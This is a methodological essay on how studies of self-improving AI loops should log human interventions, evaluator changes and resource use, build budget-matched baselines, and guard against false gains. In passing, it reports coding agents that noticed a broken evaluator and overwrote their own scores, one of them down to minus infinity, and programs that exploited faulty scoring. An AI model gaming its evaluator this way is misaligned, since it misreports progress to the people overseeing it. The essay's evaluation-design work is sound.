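| After an outage of the vision service | Declared episodes with a lost connection inconclusive | The affected test |
| After a first attempt at revising the improver | Required the method text to apply to any robot | Three unsuccessful rewrites |
| After the promotion of a revised method | Fixed the design and criteria of a fresh comparison | The promotion result, but no run of the new comparison |

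Nobody changed the model, the harness or the procedure during a run. Yang and Xu call their changes between runs design work and don't count them as self-improvement. This divides the credit correctly and gives people a good share of it. The first version gained nothing in its only run, while the second, which the researchers had redesigned, gained 42 and 18 passes in two runs. One run of the first version is too few to attribute the difference to the redesign, but without the log readers wouldn't know that the redesign was a possible cause.

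As the last column shows, the researchers saw results from the held-out sets, which the loop never read, and designed the third version of the procedure after seeing them. The held-out tasks therefore had some influence on the system they were later used to test. Yang and Xu disclose this and consider six later runs, made with the procedure frozen, their cleanest evidence. Four of these gained 24 to 42 passes on one held-out set and 25 to 48 on the other, and two kept the starting harness. Freezing the procedure prevents further tuning, but the later runs used the same held-out tasks, so the earlier influence remains. Testing on a new set of tasks would remove this doubt.

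### Who improved the improver?

The log matters even more for the study's most ambitious claim, that the system improved its own improver. A model could rewrite the method text, which is the set of instructions the proposer follows to learn from failures. In the first attempt it wrote three new versions, and none did better than the original. Each had filled up with instructions for operating this particular robot arm. The researchers then added a check that rejects any method text naming the robot's tools, parts or motions. With this check in place, the loop promoted one of three rewrites. Its harnesses passed 112 of 144 validation attempts, compared with 83 for the original method.

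A model wrote the new method, but under a constraint that people had devised after watching it fail. The comparison also favored the new method more than it appears to. The original method, in nearly the same words, had scored 117 in the first attempt, so its score of 83 was partly bad luck.

The researchers therefore did three new runs of each method. On one held-out set, the revised method's harnesses passed 229 of 297 attempts and the original's passed 166. On the other set, the counts were 214 and 138. Much of the difference comes from two runs of the original method that promoted nothing. Treating each run as a single observation gives p-values of 0.15 and 0.10, so it remains unclear whether the revised method is better. Its harnesses also touched the table twice, while the original's never did, so the revised method failed a safety criterion the researchers had set in advance.

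Some definitions of self-improvement depend on whether people intervened. In *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), Yang and Xu grade robots on six levels, from L0 to L5. A system is at L0 if it makes no lasting changes on its own, or if its lasting changes depend on human intervention during the improvement process. L5 requires independent, controlled evidence that the system's improvements are becoming more effective. Yang and Xu claim L3 for their own robot agent, which means lasting improvement that carries over to new kinds of task. For the revised method, they report one promoted step towards L4 with an unresolved advantage, and they do not claim L5. Other researchers would need a log of what people did and when to check that grading.

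### A loop that people repaired for 123 rounds

The robot that learned to stop exactly on the surface of a sphere comes from a study with the opposite arrangement. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, ran a single loop for 123 rounds, with people repairing it along the way. Coding agents could rewrite the robot's skills and task programs and install external models. People could change only the machinery that tested the robot, stored the loop's memory and described the robot's body to the agents. (Wang calls this machinery the harness, which is a narrower use of the word than usual.)

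The ratio of about two repairs to every accepted skill change comes from 113 numbered repairs and 57 changes. The robot failed in all 486 completed attempts at the target task, which was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 concerned perception, which is the first step of every task. Later steps got little practice because the robot seldom reached them.

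Wang lists the repairs by the round that exposed each problem, so readers can check the loop's successes against them. The loop's best discovery was a skill for looking around when the target was out of view. The agent asked for a suitable viewing model, found a bug in it and built the skill without human-written robot code. It took this approach only after people had repaired the evaluator, which had been attributing failures to the wrong cause. An account of the discovery should include both the agent's work and this repair.

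The ratio of repairs to accepted changes doesn't show that people did two-thirds of the work, because one repair might adjust a time limit while another redefines success. Human hours have to be measured separately. The agents also diagnosed several of the faults themselves. Some refused to edit a skill, and the reasons they gave often pointed to a real fault in the testing machinery. A good log therefore records who found each problem as well as who fixed it.

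An author who logs only code repairs will leave out other interventions that could affect the results. The researchers switched the agents to a different language model after round 75 and raised its reasoning effort in round 85. They suggested a type of vision model that the agents had not requested. They also rewrote one paragraph of the proposer's instructions. Before that edit, none of eight attempts in two rounds produced a code change, and soon afterwards eleven of twelve did, though Wang cannot prove that the edit caused the increase.

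This study also shows why an inventory needs dates. The agents' containers hid the run's files and the held-out task from round 74, but that doesn't establish that they were hidden in the 73 earlier rounds. The record of actual changes also needs to distinguish additions to the library from changes in what the robot did. The loop registered 20 external models, but the robot never called 12 of them in later task attempts.

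Wang does not estimate the effect of any one repair, because repairs, language models and external models all changed during the same run. In the study by Yang and Xu, people acted between runs, so the procedure stayed constant within each run. A reader can therefore attribute the change in that run's harness to the loop. Repairing a system only between runs is slower and may be impractical when a run lasts several weeks. Researchers who can't wait should at least save a copy of the system before and after each repair, so that someone can later test its effect.

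### Changes to the evaluator

A change to the evaluator needs its own entry. Chen and colleagues ask authors to state what changed, why, who authorised it, and the scores before and after on a fixed reference. In 14 of the 90 studies in their main census, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those 14 report no fixed external reference for the changes.

Take the coding agent that began by solving 30 of 60 tasks. Suppose that in round twelve its developers raise the time limit on the tests, because slow but correct repairs were failing. They then score the starting version and the current one under both limits:

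| Version of the agent | Old time limit | New time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | 30 | 36 |
| Current | 41 | 44 |

A graph that joins the first score under the old limit to the latest score under the new one shows a gain of 14 tasks. With the limit held constant, the gain is 11 or 8, depending on which limit is used. The log entry would give all four scores, the reason for the change and the name of the developer who approved it.

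Rescoring shows how far the scale has moved, but not whether the new evaluator is more accurate. To test accuracy, developers need a set of answers whose correct verdicts they already know, and they should report how many verdicts each evaluator gets right. This test can't replace rescoring because, as Chen and colleagues point out, testing evaluators against a fixed reference makes the evaluators comparable, but not the outputs they grade.

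Wang suggests replaying recorded attempts under any proposed change to the testing system and checking which past decisions would be different. This would have been useful for the evaluator's spherical boundary, which counted a target as reachable if it lay within 0.85 metres of the arm's base. In 276 recorded successes, the target was between 0.849 and 0.850 metres away. Replaying them under a test that had the arm try to reach the target would have shown how many were real.

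Authors also have to decide whether a new rule applies to old results. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance*, the third cycle failed partly because an integrity check wrongly required files that change during normal operation to stay the same. A person approved a corrected check for later cycles, and the failed cycle stayed on record as failed. When Yang and Xu decided to count episodes with a lost connection as inconclusive, they instead rechecked all their earlier results under the new rule and found that none changed. The first policy prevents researchers from reclassifying a failure after the fact, while the second keeps scores comparable. Researchers can get both benefits by keeping the original verdict in the log and adding the new one beside it.

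### Three hard cases

**Hosted models.** Many agents run on a vendor's model, which the vendor may update without the researchers' knowledge. Yang and Xu list this among their limitations. They store a model fingerprint with each episode to keep results from different models separate, but for a hosted model the fingerprint can reflect only what the vendor exposes. An unnoticed model change matters because a harness that suits one model can lower another's performance. When they gave a learned harness to a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its passes fell from 21 to 13 out of 99.

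Researchers can record the date of every run and repeat the starting harness on the same tasks at intervals. If its score changes, the model may have changed. This check catches only large updates, and a smaller one could still affect a comparison. Yang and Xu ran their starting harness three times on 51 tasks and got totals of 30, 30 and 31, although 20 individual tasks changed outcome between runs. They estimate that with 33 tasks and three attempts at each, they could reliably detect a difference of about 14 percentage points.

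Running the compared conditions during the same period is safer because an update then affects both. The fresh comparison of the two method texts only partly did this. Two runs of the original method ended with the starting harness, and the researchers reused that harness's recorded episodes instead of testing it again. The result therefore depends on the vendor's model not having changed in the meantime. Using a model with downloadable weights avoids the problem, if a suitable one exists.

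**Shared memory.** If two runs write to the same memory, the second can use what the first stored, so they no longer count as independent repetitions. The inventory should state which runs and agents can read each memory store, and researchers should save each store's contents at the start and end of every run. Chen and colleagues did not count an experiment on a system called SwarmRSI as a same-start comparison because the system had inherited research notes containing parts of solutions to the new tasks. One side therefore started with these partial solutions as well as a better improver.

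A memory can also contain false records of what happened. In the 123-round study, agents could request research into a missing capability. For much of the run, the testing system treated such requests as code, found that they did not move the robot and stored them as failed attempts, 88 in total. An agent then declined to work on one problem 15 times because its history appeared to show that the request was already on file. Wang recommends recording a status for every idea, such as rejected after a test, pending or never run. This helps the agents and lets readers see which ideas the loop tried.

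When one model fills several roles, the inventory should have one row for its weights, listing every role that uses them, and a separate row for the instructions that define each role. In the experiment on method texts, for example, DeepSeek-flash controlled the robot, proposed changes to its rules and rewrote the method for proposing them. Sharing a model works well when the weights are frozen, because researchers can replace one role's instructions without changing the others. They can also put another model in one of the roles. In their main runs, Yang and Xu mostly used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-pro, as the proposer. When they used the agent's own model instead, the gain was 35 passes, about the same as in the two runs of the same procedure with DeepSeek-V4-pro.

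If the agent and its improver share weights and the loop trains them, each update changes both, and the inventory should mark both as changed. Researchers also need to save the weights before each update, because they can't otherwise compare the old and new improvers from the same starting point.

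## Reporting the resources each condition used

A loop may beat its baseline because it is a better method or because it used more resources. If the loop cost $5,000 and the baseline $500, readers can't use the scores to tell these explanations apart, even if they know the total cost of the study. Authors should report resources in a table with one column per condition.

A single figure per condition still leaves out too much. Two conditions can cost the same number of dollars even if one finishes overnight and the other takes a month, or if one needs a researcher to restart it every morning. Prices also change, so *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts, which readers can multiply by the current rate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* treats a budget as a list of quantities in separate units. Authors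 who convert the list into one number should state their conversion rates and test how much the conclusion depends on them.

| Quantity | What to count | What authors easily leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Input, output and reasoning tokens for each model | Cached input, which vendors bill at a lower rate |
| Model calls | Every call by the agent and the improver | Retries, and calls a method makes to steer itself |
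| Training compute | Type of chip and hours | Training runs that the loop discarded |
| Evaluator calls | Task attempts and judgments by models | Rescoring of promising candidates |
| Wall-clock time | Start to finish, with the number of parallel processes | Outages and restarts |
| Candidates | Proposed, evaluated and promoted | Candidates that crashed |
| Data | Tasks, labels and demonstrations | Expert hints in the prompts |
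| Human hours | Supervision, repair, approval and labelling | Maintenance between runs |
| Money | Total, with prices and their date | Pilot runs |

Cached tokens need to be counted separately because they can make an agent look more efficient than it is. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents, found that the low token use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, came partly from reusing stored prompts rather than from a better strategy.

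Expert hints count as data because they can affect results as much as computation does. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve, a program-evolution system, on a problem about packing circles into a square. The system reached its developers' published result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, and in one of three runs with a minimal prompt.

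For each quantity, authors should report both the limit and the amount actually used. A condition can stop early, crash or run out of time, and its limit then overstates how much searching it did. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) compares a program-evolution system, EvoTrias, with several others. On one task, the comparison ended when EvoTrias had finished 50 iterations, and only one of the other systems had finished 50 by then.

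Authors should also state what their totals exclude. The token counts in *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), a study of agents that learn to predict which changes will help, cover 40 generations of search but omit initialization, held-out evaluation and later analysis. Because the paper lists these exclusions, readers can tell that the counts are suitable for comparing searches but understate how many tokens the whole project used.

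### Three questions about cost

Chen and colleagues separate three questions that a resource table can help answer, and a study may answer one of them well without answering the others.

**Is the finished system better on the same running budget?** Self-improvement often produces agents that do more work on each task, for instance by retrying after a failure. The starting agent might do as well if it could take as many steps. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment by Hajimiri and colleagues on web agents that build up knowledge as they work. When the researchers gave the plain agent 15 steps instead of 10 and shortened its page descriptions, the augmented agents often lost their advantage. The plain agent still used fewer tokens in most tasks.

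Zhang doesn't conclude that the unmatched comparison was wrong. That comparison shows what happens when a module is switched on, with all its overhead, which is what someone deciding whether to use it needs to know. Someone with a fixed budget needs the matched comparison. A good report therefore gives the overall effect, the resources each condition used and, if it claims efficiency, a comparison under the same resource limit.

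A budget-matched comparator tests whether the loop gains more than another search with the same budget. Only 37% of the studies in the census had one. The budget here covers all resources used to find the improved system, including those used on rejected candidates.

Whether a self-improving system is worth the money depends on the cost of building it, including human work, and on how much people will use it. A low running cost isn't enough to show that it is. *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) reports that its self-evolving harness for legal work made GPT-5.5 more accurate and cheaper per legal matter. That is a strong result about running the finished system, but a law firm would also have to count the cost of building and maintaining the harness.

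### Equal proposals can mean unequal budgets

Many studies match conditions by the number of proposals, because proposals are easy to count. Oved and colleagues measured how unequal such comparisons can be. They studied program evolution, a simple loop in which a language model edits a program, an evaluator scores it, and the best versions go into later prompts. They used the logs of 600 runs to add up the tokens in every model call that preceded each candidate.

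The OpenEvolve method used an average of 23,000 tokens per proposal, and AdaEvolve used 34,000. On one task, methods differed by up to a factor of 1.9 in the tokens they used for the same number of proposals. The usual baseline, in which the model writes each program independently from the task description alone, used 4,000 to 6,000 tokens per program, about a sixth as many as a proposal. Proposals used more because an evolution prompt includes the current program and part of the archive, and both grow during the run. Each proposal also took 1.3 to 1.8 model calls, because of retries and calls in which the method adjusted its own strategy.

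Oved and colleagues then gave independent sampling the same number of tokens, which allowed about six times as many attempts. Evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it was 23% to 28%.

Changing the unit from proposals to tokens explains less of this than the paper's title suggests. After the team removed programs that exploited faulty scoring, evolution's average advantage over sampling was 9% with equal numbers of proposals and 7% with equal numbers of tokens. Checking what the winning programs did produced the largest correction. One had scored five times the baseline on a scheduling task by placing only 3 of 300 transactions, and without such programs the advantage on that task was 2%. The result also depends on the budget. At the largest budget compared, sampling had nearly stopped improving, while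 evolution was still finding better programs.

An advantage can also remain after token use is matched. *Where Autonomy Belongs* gives each competing method the average number of tokens that EvoTrias uses in 50 iterations, and lists how many iterations or hours that allows. EvoTrias still had the highest average score on both tasks tested. Listing the iterations or hours is good practice because it shows readers how matching tokens affected the quantities that weren't matched.

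### Comparators for the search budget

A comparator should be a plausible alternative use of the money. Four are common, and each tests a different explanation of the loop's gain:

| Comparator | How it spends the budget | What it means if the loop does better |
|---|---|---|
| Best of N samples | Draws independent candidates from the starting system and keeps the highest-scoring one | Building on earlier results was worth its cost |
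| Fixed improver | Runs the same loop without letting the improver change | Letting the improver change helped over the run |
| Random search | Makes random changes within stated limits | The proposals were better than chance |
| Larger search from the initial system | Tries many more changes to the starting version | Moving on to changed versions beat searching longer near the start |

The last comparator is particularly useful when a study spends money developing a better improver. If that development cost $2,000, the original improver should get an extra $2,000 for its search.

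Best of N can be a strong baseline. Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple baselines $20 each for nine mathematical problems. Best of N, which samples programs independently, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. The second baseline, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, matched or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because the experiments were expensive, so the result on any single problem is uncertain. Although spending was equal, the baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they could evaluate many programs in parallel.

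The same team also matched time directly, giving each method 24 hours per competition in ten machine learning competitions. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in only two, while the second baseline did so in six. A study with independent sampling as its only baseline would have made AIDE look much harder to match.

A baseline that ignores feedback can also show that the feedback does harm. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested a language model that designs agents. The agent the model selected averaged 52.2 across four test sets when the prompt contained all the model's earlier designs, and 55.9 when the model ignored them. The best of the hand-made agents it started from scored 49.0, so a comparison with those agents alone would have shown a gain but not that using the earlier designs lowered the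 score.

### The research-loops experiments

Random search takes little enough compute for small teams to include it. Saponati (2026), in *research loops and self-improvement*, let coding agents modify a program that trains a small model. Each training took five minutes and each run lasted 4 hours 15 minutes, so a run could fit at most 51 trainings. The score was validation loss, for which lower is better. In the first batch of experiments, published in May 2026, Saponati ran every condition ten times, including one in which a policy picked a random hyperparameter value at each step.

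GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark beat the random policy, but GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than it. The best score so far can never get worse, so without the random policy for comparison, GPT-5.3-Codex might have seemed to be making useful progress.

These conditions all had four hours but used the time differently. Codex-Spark completed the most training runs because it spent less time reasoning, and the random policy used no language model. The comparison therefore shows which agent makes the best use of four hours, and a comparison at equal tokens might rank them differently. The two successful agents also changed the model's architecture, which a policy limited to hyperparameters may not be able to do, so some of their lead could come from having more kinds of changes to choose from. A stricter random baseline would draw from the same set of changes as the agents.

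Two later batches show why the number of experiments doesn't measure progress. Saponati first replaced the evaluator with one that always returned the same number. The agents completed about as many valid experiments as before. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex often noticed the fault and then overwrote the score, and the loop accepted each lower value as an improvement. GPT-5.5 eventually reported a score of minus infinity. In the next batch, the evaluator returned random numbers around a fixed value. None of the agents recognized that it was broken, and the loop treated every result as genuine.

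### When the budgets cannot match exactly

Matching resources exactly across conditions is often impossible. A loop can't stop halfway through a training run, and two methods that use equal tokens will rarely take equal time. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends giving every condition the same ceiling on each quantity and reporting actual use beside it. If equal ceilings don't work, authors should choose a grid of budgets before the experiment and plot performance against resources for every condition. For the example coding agent, the grid might be $1,000, $2,500, $5,000 and $10,000.

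Which method performs best can depend on the budget. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) compared language classifiers after different amounts of hyperparameter search. With fewer than ten trials, a simple logistic regression did better than a neural network, but with more trials the neural network did better. In another comparison, the best of three ways to represent words depended on the time available. The simplest was best with less than two hours, a second with between six hours and a day, and the third with ten days. An accurate comparison at a single budget could therefore have ranked any of these methods first.

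Researchers have to set the budget grid before seeing the curves, because otherwise they can pick a point where their method leads. Zhang adds that the amount a method actually uses is itself a result of the experiment, since a method may use less because it succeeded early or because it crashed. Comparing only runs that used similar amounts would therefore mix up resource use with success. Researchers should fix the ceiling in advance, along with the rule for dividing it between proposals and evaluations.

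The size of a common budget depends on which reference system's token use sets it. In *Predict Before You Modify*, the budget for coding experiments is 44 million tokens when the reference is an existing system and 146 million when it is an extended version of that system. The proposed method leads its three ablations by 3% to 4% at the larger budget. Results at both budgets would show whether that lead depends on the larger one.

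For best of N, one large sample can supply the whole curve. Suppose researchers have drawn $M$ independent candidates, with scores $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(M)}$ from lowest to highest. The average best score among $n$ of them is

$$\hat{U}_n = \sum_{j=n}^{M} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{M}{n}}\, v_{(j)}$$

The fraction is the chance that candidate $j$ is the best in a random group of $n$. With five candidates that solve 30, 31, 33, 34 and 38 tasks, the expected best of two is 35.1. The formula that Dodge and colleagues proposed gives 34.7, because it allows the same candidate to appear twice in a group. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this makes the estimate too low on average, and they recommended the version above. In a loop study, the older formula would underestimate the baseline and so overstate the loop's advantage.

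The formula applies only to independent draws, so it doesn't cover successive proposals within a loop, where each proposal depends on the earlier ones. For a loop, the independent units are complete runs. Researchers can still get results for several budgets from one long run if they save and audit the best version so far at each budget on the grid. This works only if the system doesn't plan its search around how much of its budget is left.

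### Does the loop pay for itself?

Suppose the coding agent's developers evaluate 100 proposals. Each costs $20 to produce and $30 to evaluate, so the search costs $5,000. If an audit shows that the improved agent does equally good work for 50 cents less per task, the search pays for itself after

$$\frac{\$5{,}000}{\$0.50} = 10{,}000 \text{ tasks}$$

If it also took 20 hours of human work at $100 an hour, the total cost is $7,000 and the break-even point rises to 14,000 tasks. The cost of any failed pilot runs would raise it further. At 200 tasks a day, 14,000 tasks take 70 days, and the developers may replace the underlying model before then.

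This calculation compares the loop with doing nothing. To judge the loop as a method, the developers should also spend $5,000 on the alternatives. Suppose an independent candidate costs a sixth as much to produce as a loop proposal, about $3.33, as the measurements by Oved and colleagues suggest. Evaluation still costs $30, so $5,000 buys 150 candidates:

| | Evolving loop | Fixed improver | Best of N |
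|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, without labour | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Actual spending | $5,000 | $4,700 | $5,000 |
| Candidates evaluated | 100 | 94 | 150 |
| Producing candidates | $2,000 | $1,880 | $500 |
| Evaluating candidates | $3,000 | $2,820 | $4,500 |
| Human hours | 20 | 18 | 5 |

The right comparison is therefore between the loop's finished agent and the best of 150 independent candidates, both audited in the same way and with the same running budget. With only 100 candidates, the baseline would leave about $1,700 unspent. If evaluation were free, the $2,000 that the loop spent on proposals would buy the baseline 600 candidates. But evaluation is seldom free, and Gideoni and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one agent design at $1 to $10. A token count that covers only the proposals can leave out most of the cost.

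A smaller search may be the hardest baseline to beat. Suppose a search over 30 independent candidates costs $1,000, and the best one saves 40 cents per task. The search pays for itself after 2,500 tasks. The loop costs $4,000 more and saves an extra 10 cents per task, so it becomes the better investment only after 40,000 tasks.

When the improved agent is more accurate but also more expensive to run, the developers can compare the cost per correct answer. Let $C_0$ be the cost of the search. Let the starting agent cost $c_0$ per task and solve a share $p_0$, and let the improved agent cost $c_1$ and solve a share $p_1$. The improved agent has the lower cost per correct answer once the number of tasks exceeds

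$$n = \frac{C_0}{\dfrac{p_1}{p_0}\,c_0 - c_1}$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, the improved agent never breaks even. Suppose the search costs $5,000, the starting agent solves 50% of tasks at $2 per attempt, and the improved agent costs $2.40 per attempt. If the improved agent solves 65% of tasks, it breaks even after 25,000 tasks. If it solves 60%, it never breaks even, because its accuracy and running cost have both risen by a fifth, which leaves the running cost per solved task at $4.

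El and colleagues made this calculation for agents designed by a language model. On two of their four datasets, the best agent designed without using earlier designs broke even after about 15,000 questions. The gain never justified the expense on the other two datasets or in the versions that used earlier designs. The measure works best where users can recognize a correct answer cheaply. It counts only the money spent producing a wrong answer, so it overrates an unreliable agent whose mistakes cost more than that.

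## Separating the scores that guide the loop from the scores that judge it

The break-even formula requires the improved agent's true success rate. The development score of the version a loop keeps overestimates that rate on average, because a version is more likely to be kept if its score was lucky. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, describe a loop that tried a new rule for when a coding agent should stop working on a program. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the loop adopted the change, but the agent then did worse on held-out test problems. If each of the six changed scores had been equally likely to rise or fall, there would have been a 34% chance that at least four would rise.

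### How much a loop can gain from nothing

Chen and colleagues calculate how much a loop can appear to improve through luck alone. Suppose the loop scores its starting system and then $N$ proposals, all exactly as good as the starting system, and promotes a proposal whenever it beats the current version's score. Each score is the true performance plus an independent random error drawn from the same continuous distribution.

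The loop then promotes a proposal exactly when its score is the highest so far. Any of the first $i$ scores is equally likely to be the highest of them, so score number $i$ sets a record with probability $1/i$. The starting system's score is number one, which makes the expected number of promotions

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

At the end, the loop holds the version with the highest of all $N+1$ scores. If the errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the development score has risen on average by

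$$\sigma \, m_{N+1}$$

where $m_n$ stands for the average value of the largest among $n$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true performance hasn't changed, and an audit whose errors average zero would show no gain on average.

If every version of the example coding agent solves each of the 60 tasks independently with probability one half, the standard deviation of a score is $\sqrt{60 \times \tfrac{1}{4}} = 3.87$ tasks, or about 6.5 percentage points. With 99 worthless proposals, $m_{100}$ is 2.51, so the developers should expect 4.2 promotions and a false gain of about 16 points, or nearly ten tasks. A graph of the run would climb from about 30 solved tasks to about 40 in four steps.

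| Worthless proposals | Expected promotions | False gain with 60 tasks | False gain with 240 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.9 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 16 points | 8 points |
| 999 | 6.5 | 21 points | 10 points |

The false gain depends on how many candidates the loop scored, not on how many rounds it took. Readers therefore need the number of candidates as well as the number of promotions.

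### Why real loops often show less

Some of the assumptions don't matter much. Scores on 60 tasks are whole numbers, so candidates often tie with the current version, and a tie doesn't lead to promotion. These ties lower the expected number of promotions from 4.2 to about 3.4 but leave the false gain at about 16 points.

Other assumptions matter a lot. If, more realistically, the agent always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves another 20 and has an even chance of solving each of the rest, the false gain falls to about 9 points. The errors are also correlated, because all candidates face the same tasks. An easy set raises every version's score without helping one candidate beat another. Chen and colleagues point out that with perfectly correlated errors the loop would promote nothing. Requiring a minimum lead also reduces false promotions.

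Scores from a real loop can also overstate its progress by more than the calculation suggests, because the improver may read logs from the same tasks and write edits that help only with those tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their result as a reference point rather than a bound.

A null control replaces these assumptions with a measurement. Researchers keep the number of candidates and the promotion rule the same but shuffle the feedback or allow only changes that can't help, such as rewording code comments. Saponati's evaluator that returned random numbers worked as a null control, and the loop still recorded progress.

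A full null control takes about as much compute as the loop. It takes less compute to score the starting agent ten or twenty times and put the standard deviation of those scores into the formula. However, this accounts only for randomness in the agent, not for the chance that a candidate happens to suit these particular 60 tasks.

### Recording what each task set decided

Authors use the names "validation" and "test" differently, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether a set of tasks is fit for an audit. A report should list every task set and every way the researchers or the loop used it.

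Two studies with clear divisions show what such a list looks like. *ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that trains a model to interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that evolves agents together with the evaluators that score them.

| Use of the tasks | Wang and colleagues | Iacob and colleagues |
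|---|---|---|
| Suggesting changes | A feedback set, whose errors guide the next batch of training questions | A training split, the only one whose results the improver may request |
| Choosing what to keep | A selection set, on which candidate models compete | A validation split, which decides both which agents to develop and which evaluator to use |
| Audit | External benchmarks | A test split, used only for agents the search has already selected |

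Data in separate files can still be related. Wang and colleagues also kept the patients behind their training recordings out of the development and evaluation sets, because a model could otherwise learn features of one person's heart and then be audited on recordings from the same person. A similar leak can occur for a coding agent when two bug reports from the same software project are split between training and audit.

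An audit score becomes another development score if developers use it to choose which checkpoint to report. Suppose they audit the agent after each of ten rounds, again on 60 tasks, and report the best result. If all ten versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the reported score will be about 10 points too high on average. Developers can avoid this by choosing the version before they look at any audit results. They could choose the last version promoted, for example, or the one with the highest development score. If they audit every round, they should report every result.

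Authors should also state the exact rule they used to choose the version, because "the best agent" could mean several things. Iacob and colleagues rank agents by a cautious estimate, the fifth percentile of a probability distribution for each agent's success rate. An agent that has solved 3 of 3 tasks gets 0.47, while one that has solved 27 of 30 gets about 0.77. This rule stops an agent from winning on a few lucky attempts, but it doesn't make the validation tasks suitable for an audit.

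Authors should report development and audit scores for the same versions at the same rounds, so that readers can see when the two began to separate. If they have only search scores, they should label them as such. *Organon* (2026), a study of agents for scientific discovery, labels its scores this way in its analysis of how the agents changed themselves, and warns that they can differ from the private or re-measured results elsewhere in the paper.

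### Gains that transferred only in part

The Mendel Gödel Machine gained much less on two outside benchmarks than on the tasks it evolved on. The comparison method in the same study makes this more informative. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, gave an earlier system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the same starting agent and the same number of evaluations and edits:

| Tasks | Starting agent | Gain, Huxley-Gödel Machine | Gain, Mendel Gödel Machine |
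|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Polyglot tasks used for evolution | 50.8% | +27.1 | +42.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | −3.4 | +10.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | +1.6 | +13.3 |

Both methods made large gains on the evolution tasks, but only one kept a substantial part of its gain on other benchmarks. A reader who saw only the first row would expect both agents to be useful on other tasks.

Luck explains little of the Mendel Gödel Machine's shortfall. When Liu and colleagues put the finished harness around a stronger language model, it solved 218 of the 225 tasks in the full Polyglot benchmark (96.9%). Even if all seven failures were among the 165 tasks outside the evolution set, the agent solved 96% of those. The harness apparently works well on new tasks of the same kind and less well on repairs to large codebases. This test doesn't show how much the evolution contributed, because Liu and colleagues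 don't report the stronger model's score with the starting harness. They acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

In the electrocardiogram study, three rounds raised average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks from 34.6% to 56.0%. Gains on individual benchmarks ranged from 9 to 36 points, so the average is a poor guide to how much a user of the model would benefit. Wang and colleagues also found that continuing to correct errors on the feedback set brought diminishing gains on the external benchmarks. They recommend checking whether progress on the feedback set transfers, which researchers can do only if they have kept that set separate from the benchmarks.

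### Promotion rules that control false acceptances

An audit shows how much of the gain was real, but by then the loop has built on changes it accepted by mistake. Some researchers have therefore designed promotion rules that limit these false acceptances during the run.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three sources of false promotions. Picking the best of several candidates favours the lucky ones, and testing over many rounds gives candidates more opportunities to pass by chance. The third source is harder to correct for, because once the improver has learned from results on a set of tasks, its next candidates depend on those tasks, and ordinary significance tests assume that they don't.

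Their rule, REUSE, handles all three while using one fixed set of evaluation tasks throughout the run:

1. Before the run, the researchers draw the evaluation tasks independently of everything that will shape the search. The improver gets separate development data.
2. In round $t$, the improver proposes $K$ candidates. Each one attempts the same evaluation tasks as the current version.
3. For each candidate, the rule counts the tasks that only the candidate solved ($n_+$) and those that only the current version solved ($n_-$). It then calculates the probability of at least $n_+$ heads in $n_+ + n_-$ tosses of a fair coin.
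4. A candidate passes if this probability is below a set fraction of the round's error allowance. If several pass, the rule promotes the one with the largest average gain.
5. The improver learns only which candidate won, if any. It never sees scores or results on individual tasks.

After $p$ earlier promotions, the allowance for each comparison in round $t$ is

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

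where $\alpha$ is the error probability for the whole run. Even a bare decision tells the improver something about the evaluation tasks. The $p$ promotions could have fallen in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ different sets of rounds, with $K$ possible winners each time, so REUSE divides the allowance among all these possible histories. A further factor of $K$ covers the choice within the round, and the terms in $t$ and $p$ keep the total below $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every promotion in the run is then a true improvement.

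The threshold rises steeply. Suppose $\alpha = 0.05$, each round has eight candidates, and each allowance is split equally between the coin-toss test and a lower bound on the size of the gain. In round 1, a candidate that breaks nothing must fix at least 11 tasks that the current version fails. In round 50, after three promotions, it must fix at least 48. The example coding agent starts with only 30 unsolved tasks, so a set of 60 is far too small for this rule.

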